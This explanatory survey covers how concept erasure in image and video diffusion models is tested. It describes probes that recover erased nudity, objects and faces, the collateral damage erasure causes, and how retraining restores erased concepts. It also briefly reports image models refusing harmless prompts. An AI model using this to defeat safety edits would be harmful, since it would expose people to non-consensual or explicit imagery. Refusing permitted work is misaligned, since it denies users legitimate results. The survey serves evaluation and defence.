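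Removing explicit content outright also damages neighbouring concepts, such as swimwear, but the edit doesn't have to preserve explicit content. It applies regardless of who is depicted, while an edit that removes only the pairing has to generalise to people who weren't in its training examples. A model that has lost only the pairing can still generate both parts, so a new adapter or an uploaded photograph may be enough to recombine them. If explicit content has been removed, someone would first have to restore the model's ability to generate it.

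For open-weight models, removing explicit content is therefore the better-supported choice, even though it also prevents legitimate uses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the model able to generate both explicit content and real people, and block explicit output whenever the prompt names a real person or the user uploads a photograph of someone.

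## How do testers find out what an erased model still holds?

An edited model that no longer draws nudity when the prompt says "nudity" may still be able to draw it. Residual knowledge is what the model can still produce by other means, and a probe is a test designed to reveal it. Residual knowledge matters most in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can try every method of eliciting it.

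Early evaluations often relied on a small number of direct prompts for the erased concept, according to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Newer evaluations also try other kinds of input. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), for example, tests whether concepts return through learned text vectors or specially chosen starting noise, and many methods that pass on ordinary prompts fail these tests.

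In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods with several kinds of probe, generating more than 100,000 images. They used each method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove ten kinds of object, such as churches and garbage trucks, and three artists' styles. They did not test the removal of nudity or real people.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two hypotheses about what an edit does. In avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides generation, so generation is guided away from the concept, but the model could still produce it. In destruction, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt.

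Bayes' rule shows the difference:

P(x|c) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x)

P(x) is the chance that the model generates picture x without a prompt, and P(c|x) measures how well prompt c fits that picture. Avoidance changes how the model responds to the prompt but leaves P(x) mostly unchanged, while destruction lowers P(x).

Suppose 1% of a model's unprompted pictures contain a church. After an avoidance edit, the prompt "church" might produce no churches, but 1% of unprompted pictures would still contain one, and some other input might raise that share again. If a destruction edit reduced P(x) to zero for every picture of a church, the product would be zero for every prompt. Real edits don't reach zero, and generators follow this rule only roughly, so in practice the two kinds of edit differ in degree.

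ESD shows that a method can aim for destruction but achieve avoidance. Its formula makes pictures of the concept less likely even without a prompt, which is destruction. But its training adjusts only the estimates the model makes when the prompt names the concept, so avoidance is a more natural result.

### Searching for an input

Two of the probes search for an input that makes the edited model produce the concept again, without changing its weights. One learns a new text vector from pictures of the concept, as textual inversion does for a person's likeness. The other searches for a string of existing tokens. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased objects in the edited models' images, and how often it recognised unrelated objects.

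| Method | Plain prompt | Learned vector | Searched wording | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

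All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, with only small differences between them. With a learned vector, the UCE models drew erased objects almost as reliably as unrelated ones, so the edit had barely reduced their ability to draw the erased objects. RECE, which repeats UCE's edit to block alternative vectors, did much better than UCE against wording found by search but only slightly better against learned vectors.

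The search uses pictures of the concept, so a learned vector could supply information about the concept instead of revealing what the model still holds. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same kind of search had no effect after erasure by gradient ascent, even though the vector could have carried just as much information.

### Supplying part of a picture

Other probes give the model visual context instead of changing the prompt. In the inpainting probe, the model receives a picture of the erased concept with the middle hidden and has to fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

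Most of each picture stayed visible, and a classifier can often recognise a church from its edges, which may be why every method appeared to fail. Lu and colleagues also calculated CLIP scores for the hidden part alone, and these separate the methods better. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The hidden part is also the relevant one for an image editor, where the user supplies the person and the model draws only what changes.

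In the diffusion completion probe, the original model starts generating an image and the edited model finishes it from the partly denoised latent. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased object when the edited model took over very early or somewhat later.

| Method | Very early handover | Somewhat later handover |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
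| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The half-finished latent may already contain the outline of a church by the handover, and an edited model that still holds information about what churches look like can then add the detail. STEREO's figure rose most sharply with the later handover, from 3.2% to 21.2%, although it had resisted both kinds of searched input. The probe is useful for diagnosis but not for misuse, because it requires the original model, which can already draw the church.

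### Changing the path from noise to picture

Disturbing the denoising process may also make a model generate an erased concept again. The noise-based probe adds extra random noise at each step, using the original prompt and no training or input search. The classifier recognised the erased object in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. For some objects, including churches, the probe succeeded where both input searches had failed.

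The final version of the study adds a probe that uses a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in half-finished latents, to steer the latent towards the concept at each step. The probe recovered erased objects 45.6% of the time after UCE and 47.8% after ESD-x. Combining it with extra noise raised these figures to 75.6% and 73.3%, but the combination reached only 4.1% after gradient ascent.

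This kind of steering adds outside knowledge, because the small classifier has learned what the concept looks like. The classifier can steer a latent toward looking more like a church, but the edited model still has to generate the bricks and windows, and after gradient ascent it mostly couldn't.

### Watching a concept disappear

Testers can also track a concept during erasure. Lu and colleagues prompted the model with the concept's name at successive stages and looked at what it generated instead.

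Gradient ascent and task vectors gradually degraded the concept and shifted it towards something similar, and the replacements became fairly consistent from one picture to the next. ESD-x and ESD-u caused a more abrupt change, with more varied replacements that resembled the model's unprompted pictures. These results fit the two hypotheses, which predict that the model will fall back on its unprompted pictures if the name merely stops guiding it, and will produce increasingly bad versions of the concept if the concept itself is damaged.

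Tracing shows how a method works but not how much knowledge is left, so it can only supplement the other probes. It also requires copies of the model saved partway through the edit, which usually only the developer has.

### Thorough removal and its price

The probes together suggest that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u are near avoidance and gradient ascent is near destruction. Other methods are harder to place. For example, learned vectors recovered the objects erased by the task vector edit only 6.2% of the time, but steering with a classifier recovered them 30.2% of the time. A tester who used only input searches would have judged the edit far more thorough than it was.

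The methods that best resisted learned vectors also did the most damage to unrelated objects. Gradient ascent, STEREO and the task vector left these objects recognisable in 52.2% to 60.4% of pictures, compared with 70.4% to 75.0% for the other four methods. Going from UCE to gradient ascent reduced recovery by a learned vector from 71.2% to 0.6%, but also lowered recognition of unrelated objects by 23 percentage points.

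The figures don't suggest that gradient ascent resists probes only because it made the model worse at generating everything. The classifier recognised erased objects 0.6% of the time and unrelated ones 52.2% of the time, whereas general damage alone should have made the two rates about equal. With UCE they are close, at 71.2% and 75.0%.

Seven methods tested on one old image model are too few to show that thorough removal always damages a model this much. But the pattern is clear enough that testers shouldn't count a low recovery rate as a success until they have also checked what else the model lost.

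### Tests on explicit content

Objects are easy to test because a classifier can recognize them and the images aren't disturbing to look at. For explicit content, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"). It compares 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. The methods include edits to the weights, steering methods and a model trained on cleaner data.

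The researchers began by checking the tests. They used the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 8,015 pictures from four existing collections of prompts, and had three experts label each picture. The labels that came with I2P, the standard collection, contained significant inconsistencies.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Pictures showing nudity | Pictures showing any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
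| I2P | 4,703 | 15.52% | 41.02% |
| Offensive forum messages (4chan) | 500 | 15.00% | 23.13% |
| A prompt-sharing site (Lexica) | 404 | 13.78% | 54.37% |
| Written from templates | 30 | 27.33% | 75.83% |

Only 15.52% of the I2P pictures showed nudity before any edit, so an edit that lowers the rate to 2% has removed about 87% of the nudity, not 98%. The forum messages were all highly offensive but produced the fewest unsafe pictures, partly because many were opinions that described nothing to draw. A tester who picks prompts by how offensive they sound will therefore underestimate what a model can produce.

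Chen and colleagues found that training against adversarial inputs greatly improved resistance to hostile prompts. Methods that act on the model's internal representation of images also did well. More training data did little for most methods. Stronger erasure often lowered the quality of other pictures, so the trade-off that Lu and colleagues found with objects seems to hold for explicit content too.

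### Starting from the right noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether an edited model could still turn a plausible grid of starting noise into a picture of the erased concept. They used inversion, which works backwards from a finished picture to a grid that would produce it. They reasoned that if the concept were really gone, no plausible grid should lead to a good picture of it.

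They tested nine methods on six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, though not every method on every concept. In each case the edited model could accurately reproduce pictures of the erased concept. The average score was at least 25 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, or a typical error of about 14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Many quite different starting grids could also produce the same picture.

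To judge whether the grids were plausible, they compared them with those for everyday photographs:

relative distance = distance of the erased concept's grids from ordinary noise ÷ distance of everyday pictures' grids from ordinary noise

Each distance compares the likelihood of the grids with that of ordinary random noise. If the erased concept's grids are 5 units away and the everyday ones are 2 units away, the relative distance is 2.5. A value of 1 means the erased concept is as easy to reach as anything else. The highest value in the study was only 2.49, for ESD on parachutes. Many edited models scored about the same as the original, and some scored below 1.

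The study was an early sign that edits mostly cut the link between a word and a picture. But it is weaker evidence about what the weights contain than it appears to be, because a starting grid holds exactly as many numbers as the compressed picture and could carry much of the picture itself. The likelihood measure might not reveal this. A grid's likelihood under ordinary random noise depends only on the sum of its squared values, and a grid with a faint church in it can have the same sum as one without.

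*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this worry was justified. Unconstrained inversion could make even a randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing, reproduce the target. The paper's probe rejects paths on which the latent's values shrink far below those in normal generation, and it still recovered erased concepts from models edited with existing methods. So the earlier conclusion probably holds, but a picture that resembles the concept isn't enough to prove it. Inversion probes need a control, ideally a model that never learned the concept.

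### Why a single try misleads

A user who gets an unwanted result can press the button again. If each try brings back the erased concept with probability r, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Success rate per try (r) | Tries needed for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |

If an edit reduces how often a model produces the erased concept from 20% of tries to 1%, someone running the model at home needs 230 tries instead of 11 for a 90% chance of producing it. Those 230 tries might take an evening. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of tries or notice someone repeating a request, so the same 1% is a much smaller problem there.

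Small tests can miss a concept that an erased model still produces occasionally. If a tester generates 100 pictures and none shows the concept, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, a user would need 76 tries for a 90% chance of getting at least one picture that shows the concept.

The usual benchmarks can miss a concept that a model still holds because they fix the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so each prompt always produces the same picture. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and varied only the noise. Nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures from edited models still contained the supposedly erased concept. Even among prompts that had produced nothing forbidden with the benchmark's seed, the concept came back with other seeds in up to 55% of pictures, depending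 on the method.

None of this required an attack. The prompts were unchanged and the noise was the kind that any user gets by default. The researchers attribute the failure to the way the edits are trained. Only some starting grids lead to the concept, so training that picks grids at random spends most of its few steps on ones that were already safe. Their remedy gives each grid a weight in training:

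weight = classifier's score for this grid ÷ average score of the batch

The score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's confidence that the resulting picture shows the concept. If four grids score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and dividing each score by it gives weights of 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Nearly all the training then goes to the first grid, which still produces the concept.

Adding this to four existing methods reduced the return of nudity under new seeds by 67.2% on average. This is a real improvement, but only a modest obstacle to someone willing to keep trying. If each try started with a 20% chance of producing nudity, this reduction would raise the number of tries needed for a 90% chance of producing it at least once from 11 to 34.

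The formula also affects how to read some of the probes. For the noise-based probe, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to choose the one closest to the concept, whereas a plain prompt got a single try. Plain prompts succeeded 4.4% of the time against UCE, and 24 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 66% of the time. The probe succeeded only 21.9% of the time, so extra tries alone could explain the increase for UCE. They could explain most of the increase for ESD-u, where plain prompts succeeded 1.0% of the time. At that rate, 24 tries would give 21%, and the probe reached 27.7%.

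The tries are unlikely to be fully independent, which is probably why UCE's figure is so far below 66%. Some prompts work much better than others, and some objects are much easier to bring back. Suppose one prompt in five always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.2, but someone who keeps retrying a single prompt still has only a one in five chance of ever succeeding. Testers therefore need many prompts and many seeds for each, and should report how the successes are spread.

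### Probing video models

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends learned-vector probes to video. The probe keeps the whole video model frozen and learns vectors for a few made-up words, using clips of the concept from the unedited model. These vectors can end up capturing things that often appear with the concept, such as grass and leashes instead of a dog. To penalise vectors that recover only the surroundings, the probe also compares the model's predicted clip with the reference clips.

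Testers tried three ways of suppressing a concept. Two of them, NegPrompt and SAFREE, only steer the video during generation and remove nothing from the model, so one would expect probing to bring the concept back. On CogVideoX-2B, probing brought nudity back to 56.16% of frames for both, compared with 56.14% for the unedited model.

The more informative results are for T2VUnlearning, which does retrain the model.

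| Model | Unedited | After T2VUnlearning | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.14% | 19.63% | 28.90% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.08% | 11.12% | 12.40% |
| Wan 2.2 | 67.28% | 18.64% | 31.28% |

On CogVideoX-2B and Wan 2.2, the probe recovered about a quarter of the nudity that the edit had removed, but on CogVideoX-5B it recovered only about 3%. For ten kinds of object on CogVideoX-2B, recognition fell from 56.23% to 7.44% after T2VUnlearning and rose to 10.32% after probing. These recoveries are small compared with those for UCE on still images, but the probes and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

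The kind of probe made a large difference. On CogVideoX-2B, searching for prompts in ordinary wording raised the nudity rate only from 19.63% to 20.45%, while learned vectors reached 28.90%. A developer who ran only the first search might have concluded that there was nothing more to find.

A tester who looks only at the overall rate can also miss increases in individual categories. In the same model, T2VUnlearning cut NudeNet's detections of exposed female breasts from 1,003 to 377, and probing raised them to 615. But detections of male genitalia rose from 13 to 56 after the edit, before any probing. On CogVideoX-5B they fell from 14 to zero, so the increase isn't a general property of the method.

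Xie and colleagues also report that suppressed concepts gradually return over the course of a clip. They measure this by averaging the classifier's score at each frame position over many clips. Their evidence is thin. For parachutes, scores under the steering methods peaked in the early and middle frames instead of rising steadily. For nudity, they describe a gradual rise, but with NegPrompt on CogVideoX-2B the variance between frame positions was only 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01 around an average score of 0.26. A viewer wouldn't notice so small a change. Averaging over clips can also hide a concept that returns at different moments in different clips, so this curve could miss the brief reappearances that FADE's reactivation gap was designed to catch.

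For real people, the study covers Barack Obama and Donald Trump, with T2VUnlearning as the only edit. The scores measure facial similarity.

| Model and person | Unedited | After the edit | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, Obama | 0.465 | 0.268 | 0.283 |
| CogVideoX-2B, Trump | 0.650 | 0.262 | 0.297 |
| CogVideoX-5B, Obama | 0.655 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| CogVideoX-5B, Trump | 0.623 | 0.123 | −0.007 |

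The faces barely came back. Xie and colleagues describe Obama's result on the larger model as a 57.5% relative improvement, but the score was only 0.095, which means almost no resemblance. They suggest that the clothes and background can't restore a face once an edit has disrupted it, because a face is a fine detail in one small region.

For Trump on the larger model, the probe scored below the 0.123 that the plain prompt had already reached, so it failed to find even the likeness that his name alone could produce. Xie and colleagues treat this result as a sign that too little was left for the probe to find, but they also note that a failed recovery doesn't prove that a concept is gone. Here the low score may be due more to a weak search than to successful erasure.

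## What else does a model lose when a concept is removed?

Removing a concept usually makes a model worse at other things too, and Lu and colleagues found that the most thorough edits did the most damage. The main cause is entanglement, meaning that a model uses some of the same numbers to represent different concepts. Horses and donkeys appear in similar captions and have similar legs, ears and coats, so an edit that changes how the model draws one tends to change how it draws the other. *OrthoEraser* (2026) suggests that harmless concepts are affected because the direction for an unwanted concept is usually not at right angles to their directions, so removing it also removes part of them.

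Removing a concept can also damage related concepts. Erasing horses, for example, can make a model worse at drawing donkeys. Harmless things that often appear with the target can suffer too, such as people when nudity is erased. The model may also still draw each object but get the number, positions or colors of the objects wrong.

### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues, who proved that overlap sets a minimum on the damage, also estimated the overlap itself. They recorded activations from one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 halfway through generation. For each concept they then counted the share of its activations that lay close to those of a neighbouring concept. This share, κ, was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. Their bound is

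γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where γ is the average change in the activations for other concepts, ε is the highest rate at which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L is how strongly the pictures respond to a change in activations. With ε and L fixed, the minimum for dogs is 0.89 / 0.27 = 3.3 times the minimum for castles. When the researchers used STEREO to erase each concept, the activations of neighbouring concepts moved by 257.0 for dogs and 75.9 for castles, a ratio of 3.4.

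This match is encouraging, but the proof assumes that the share of the dog region that overlaps other concepts equals the share of other prompts that fall in the overlap. That is a strong assumption, because most prompts have nothing to do with dogs.

The text encoder can't be the only source of entanglement. In FLUX, the T5 encodings of the five concepts tested showed no measurable overlap with those of neighbouring concepts. Yet after ESD was used to erase dogs, cats or castles, FLUX kept only 36% to 41% of its ability to draw neighbouring concepts, compared with 95% to 99% for unrelated concepts.

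### Related concepts

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods by erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time. The table shows six of the methods, with the original model's ability to draw other things set at 100%.

| Method | Erased concept absent | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
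| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of its neighbours. Four of the five targets were animals with high overlap, so the average is probably worse than it would be for a random list of objects.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found wider damage. The researchers tested six removal methods, including UCE, MACE and ESD. They wrote 5,056 prompts by combining 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four pictures per prompt. The share of pictures that correctly showed a concept the model was supposed to keep fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%.

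That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores for unrelated concepts above. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because they let damage spread through shared attributes. In one example, models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. Erasing a concept also didn't reliably remove specific kinds of it. Models edited to erase "vehicle" still produced a vehicle more than 91% of the time when prompted for particular vehicles.

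### The choice of anchor

The choice of anchor concept affects how much an edit damages related concepts. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each. They first used the empty prompt as the anchor and erased one concept at a time. Erasing the English springer spaniel made the model worse at drawing other dogs but had little effect on most other concepts. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which got worse after almost any edit. The original model had drawn these correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model has learned poorly may be easily damaged even by edits to unrelated concepts.

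The researchers then tried seven anchors for one concept in each of the five groups. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the concept. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best choice in every group was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel. This makes sense because the model has to change less to draw a different spaniel than to draw nothing in particular.

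Their method, AGE, searches for such an anchor automatically. For an erased concept e, it looks for the anchor a that maximises

‖ε̂(e) − ε̂₀(a)‖² + λ · ‖ε̂(a) − ε̂₀(a)‖²

where ε̂ is the edited model's noise estimate and ε̂₀ the original's. The left-hand term is small for synonyms, which rules them out. The right-hand term is large for concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which tend to be close relatives. Training then adjusts the weights to make the same sum small, and the two steps alternate.

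Bui and colleagues erased five kinds of object at once and checked whether the model could still generate five others. They counted an object as present if it was among an image classifier's top five guesses.

| Method | Erased objects absent | Other objects recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 16.9 |
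| AP, an earlier method | 96.1% | 79.9% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

UCE did the most damage in this test, where it erased five concepts completely. It preserved related concepts best in Wang and colleagues' test, where it erased one concept at a time and left about a fifth of it behind. Ranking methods by their side effects is therefore of little use unless they erase similar amounts.

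AGE's advantage on this test is large, but a close anchor can make the erasure incomplete. When *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* used AGE to erase the tench, a freshwater fish, a classifier still found a tench in 63.8% of pictures, down from 96.8% before the erasure. A close anchor can also cause problems when the erased concept is a real person, because the closest concept to one actor may be another actor, who would then appear in pictures meant for the first.

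### Things that appear alongside the target

Almost every picture of nudity contains a person, so an edit meant to remove nudity can easily remove people too. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* introduces the CARE score to measure this. The score is unrelated to Upman and colleagues' erasure method, which is also called CARE. After nudity is erased, the model generates pictures from prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". CLIP then compares each picture with the word "person" and 80 unrelated object names, and the score is the share of pictures for which "person" fits best.

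| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| ReCARE (the paper's method) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The scores correlate well with human counts (r = 0.905), but individual scores are unreliable. UCE scores 0.83 for "person" in one table of the paper and 0.91 in another. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a similar network, raised AdvUnlearn's score from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of any model, including the unedited one. The paper still describes the ranking as consistent.

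A separate test supports the lower figure for AdvUnlearn. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT make 200 nudity prompts harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". They then used a question-answering model to score how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The score fell from 0.273 to 0.097 after AdvUnlearn, but only to 0.248 after ESD and 0.268 after UCE.

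### Placing, counting and matching attributes

Komaei Koma and colleagues mainly studied composition, the ability to draw "a green banana and a brown dog" with each colour on the right object. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 versions of existing methods, then tested the resulting models on prompts unrelated to nudity. The composition score below averages eight skills, including colour, texture, counting and position.

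| Method | Nudity removed | Composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.321 | 17.87 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 22.97 |

On a second benchmark, AdvUnlearn drew single objects correctly 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. But it drew two requested objects together only 19.9% of the time, down from the original model's 35.1%. Across all the methods on this benchmark, the average relative drop was largest for drawing two objects together, at 36.8%. The next largest was for placing objects correctly, at 33.3%, but the original model did this only 3.3% of the time.

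The researchers describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but ACE and UCE don't fit it. The erasure figures come from ordinary prompts, and attacks can still make UCE produce the removed concept, so UCE may have kept its composition partly because it removed less. ACE's result is harder to explain, though its position score still fell by 31%.

Saha and colleagues measured how often an attribute moves from the erased object to another one, the problem that HGSS tries to prevent. With prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", the original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in about 35% of pictures. After the first object was erased, the share rose to 52–61%. In one case, the model's attention to the word "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

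### Why average scores miss the damage

Tests with FID and CLIP score use thousands of everyday captions. If 50 of 10,000 captions mention a donkey and an edit ruins every donkey, 99.5% of the pictures are unaffected. In Bui and colleagues' test, AP and AGE differed by only 0.2 in FID, but AGE kept 95.6% of the other objects, compared with 79.9% for AP.

Composition errors are hard to detect because the image can still contain every object and colour requested. If the prompt asks for a green banana and a brown dog, for example, the model may swap the colours. FID doesn't use the prompt, and text encoders like CLIP's often treat a sentence roughly as a bag of words. AdvUnlearn's composition score fell by 36.6%, while its FID rose by only 0.61.

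After erasing nudity, MACE and AdvUnlearn had almost identical CLIP scores (0.2931 and 0.2925), although their scores for "person" were 0.95 and 0.36. The loss of people ought to show up more clearly in CLIP scores, because people are common in everyday captions. A low average can mean that every picture is slightly worse or that one important thing is missing. Some newer papers check directly for missing content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, for instance, counts the pictures in which no recognisable person remains.

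### Protecting what should stay

Putting the target's neighbours in the preserve set can reduce the damage to them, but it may also weaken the erasure. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Erasing More Than Intended?* by erasing cats. Preserving houses, boats and elephants didn't help. Preserving tigers and panthers improved pictures of related animals, but distortions remained, and cats gradually came back as the preserve set grew. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it fits the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe.

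Amara and colleagues also tried broader anchors, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, and saw no consistent improvement. Bui and colleagues' results may explain this, since a closely related concept worked better than a general category. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms helped more, with an average score for freedom from visible distortions of 78.3%, compared with 71.9% for erasing the concept alone and 71.4% for erasing it with something unrelated.

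ReCARE builds its preserve set, the words it protects during training, from pictures of the target. It generates 500 pictures, uses CLIP to find the words that fit them best, and discards words that are too close to the target ("naked") or irrelevant to it. That leaves 40 to 70 words, and the whole process takes about half an hour. Learned-vector attacks brought nudity back in 11.1% of ReCARE's pictures and 19.6% of STEREO's, so ReCARE doesn't seem to have preserved the ability to generate people by erasing less.

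The exact words used in training matter a lot. Changing one harmless word in STEREO's training from "person" to "figure" raised the share of pictures in which a detector found a person from 64% to 92%. Someone choosing the words by hand would have little reason to expect this.

Other remedies only partly separate the target from other concepts. *HOSE* (2026), which tries to limit the edit to directions specific to the target, reports that suppressing "tench" also suppresses watery backgrounds and repetitive textures. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that training on reference pictures as well as words can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

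### Who bears the cost

Removing nudity can also make a model worse at showing ordinary parts of the body. Chen and colleagues measured how much more an edit removes breasts, genitals and buttocks than feet, armpits and bellies. If it removes 80% of the sexual parts and 70% of the others, the difference is 10 points. ESD-x and AdvUnlearn scored about 10 points, but UCE and MACE only about 3.4. SalUn scored −6.4, so it removed a larger share of the ordinary parts than of the sexual ones. Chen and colleagues think SalUn learned to associate the whole body with nudity from its explicit training pictures. A small difference isn't always a sign of damage, because putting clothes on a nude figure also covers its belly, but that wouldn't explain a negative difference.

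Relying on NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, may lead to this kind of damage. Farashah and colleagues ran two detectors on the same pictures, which FLUX generated from a set of attack prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge safety, flagged 11.5% as sexual. After the researchers edited the model, NudeNet still flagged some pictures of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. A developer who strengthens an edit until NudeNet finds nothing could also stop the model from generating people in summer clothes.

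This loss may affect images of women more than images of men. Gong and colleagues found that RECE and nearly every other method they compared were biased towards removing female nudity. Images of clothed women may well be worse too, but the CARE score can't be used to check this because its prompts use only "a person". ReCARE, however, might protect men less than women, because its published examples of words to protect include "woman", "lady" and "goddess" but no male equivalents.

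For classical art, the clearest measurements come from erasing artists rather than nudity. Amara and colleagues erased 15 artists one at a time and checked others with similar styles. CLIP recognised the similar styles in 69.0% of the original model's pictures, 61.0% after UCE, 40.3% after ESD and 22.8% after a method called Receler. Erasing Degas, for example, visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Removing a living artist's style at their request could therefore also affect how the model imitates painters who made no such request.

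Medical users already face restrictions from company rules. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* used only four generators to create photographs of patients with 14 diseases, because the rules for DALL-E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion prohibited such images. The problem extends beyond medicine. *OVERT* (2025) tested five leading image models on 4,600 harmless prompts and found widespread unnecessary refusals. Users can see when a model refuses, but a medical illustrator using an edited model may get a distorted body and have no way of knowing that an edit to remove nudity caused it.

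## Does removal last when others can retrain the model?

Removal usually doesn't last. Most erasures weaken when someone trains the model further, even when they aren't trying to restore the concept. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it for as long as they like, and with enough explicit pictures they could probably teach nudity to a model that had never seen any. Since developers can't expect an erasure to survive unlimited effort, it is more useful to measure how much effort recovery takes and how good the results are.

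Deliberate recovery means training the model to produce the erased concept again. Accidental return happens when someone trains the model on something else, such as pictures of their dog, and the concept comes back. Accidental return is better evidence that the model still had some knowledge of the concept, because if the new pictures don't show it, the model can't have learned it from them.

### Accidental return

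*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often a detector recognised the erased people. EraseDiff is another fine-tuning method.

| Method | Right after erasure | After training on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
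| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Objects erased with ESD also came back, rising from 19.2% to 99.0%. Sometimes they appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for them. One model from which cars and several other objects had been erased drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the return of erased concepts to overlap between directions in the model's weights. Suppose an erased face depends on the direction (1, 0), and learning new faces moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of movement in the new training then moves the weights 0.6 units along the erased face's direction. They prove a version of this for a much simpler, linear model, and conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. But their formula uses the smallest overlap between the concept and any direction in the new training. That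 overlap is zero if even one direction is unrelated to the concept, so the proof seems to cover fewer cases than they claim.

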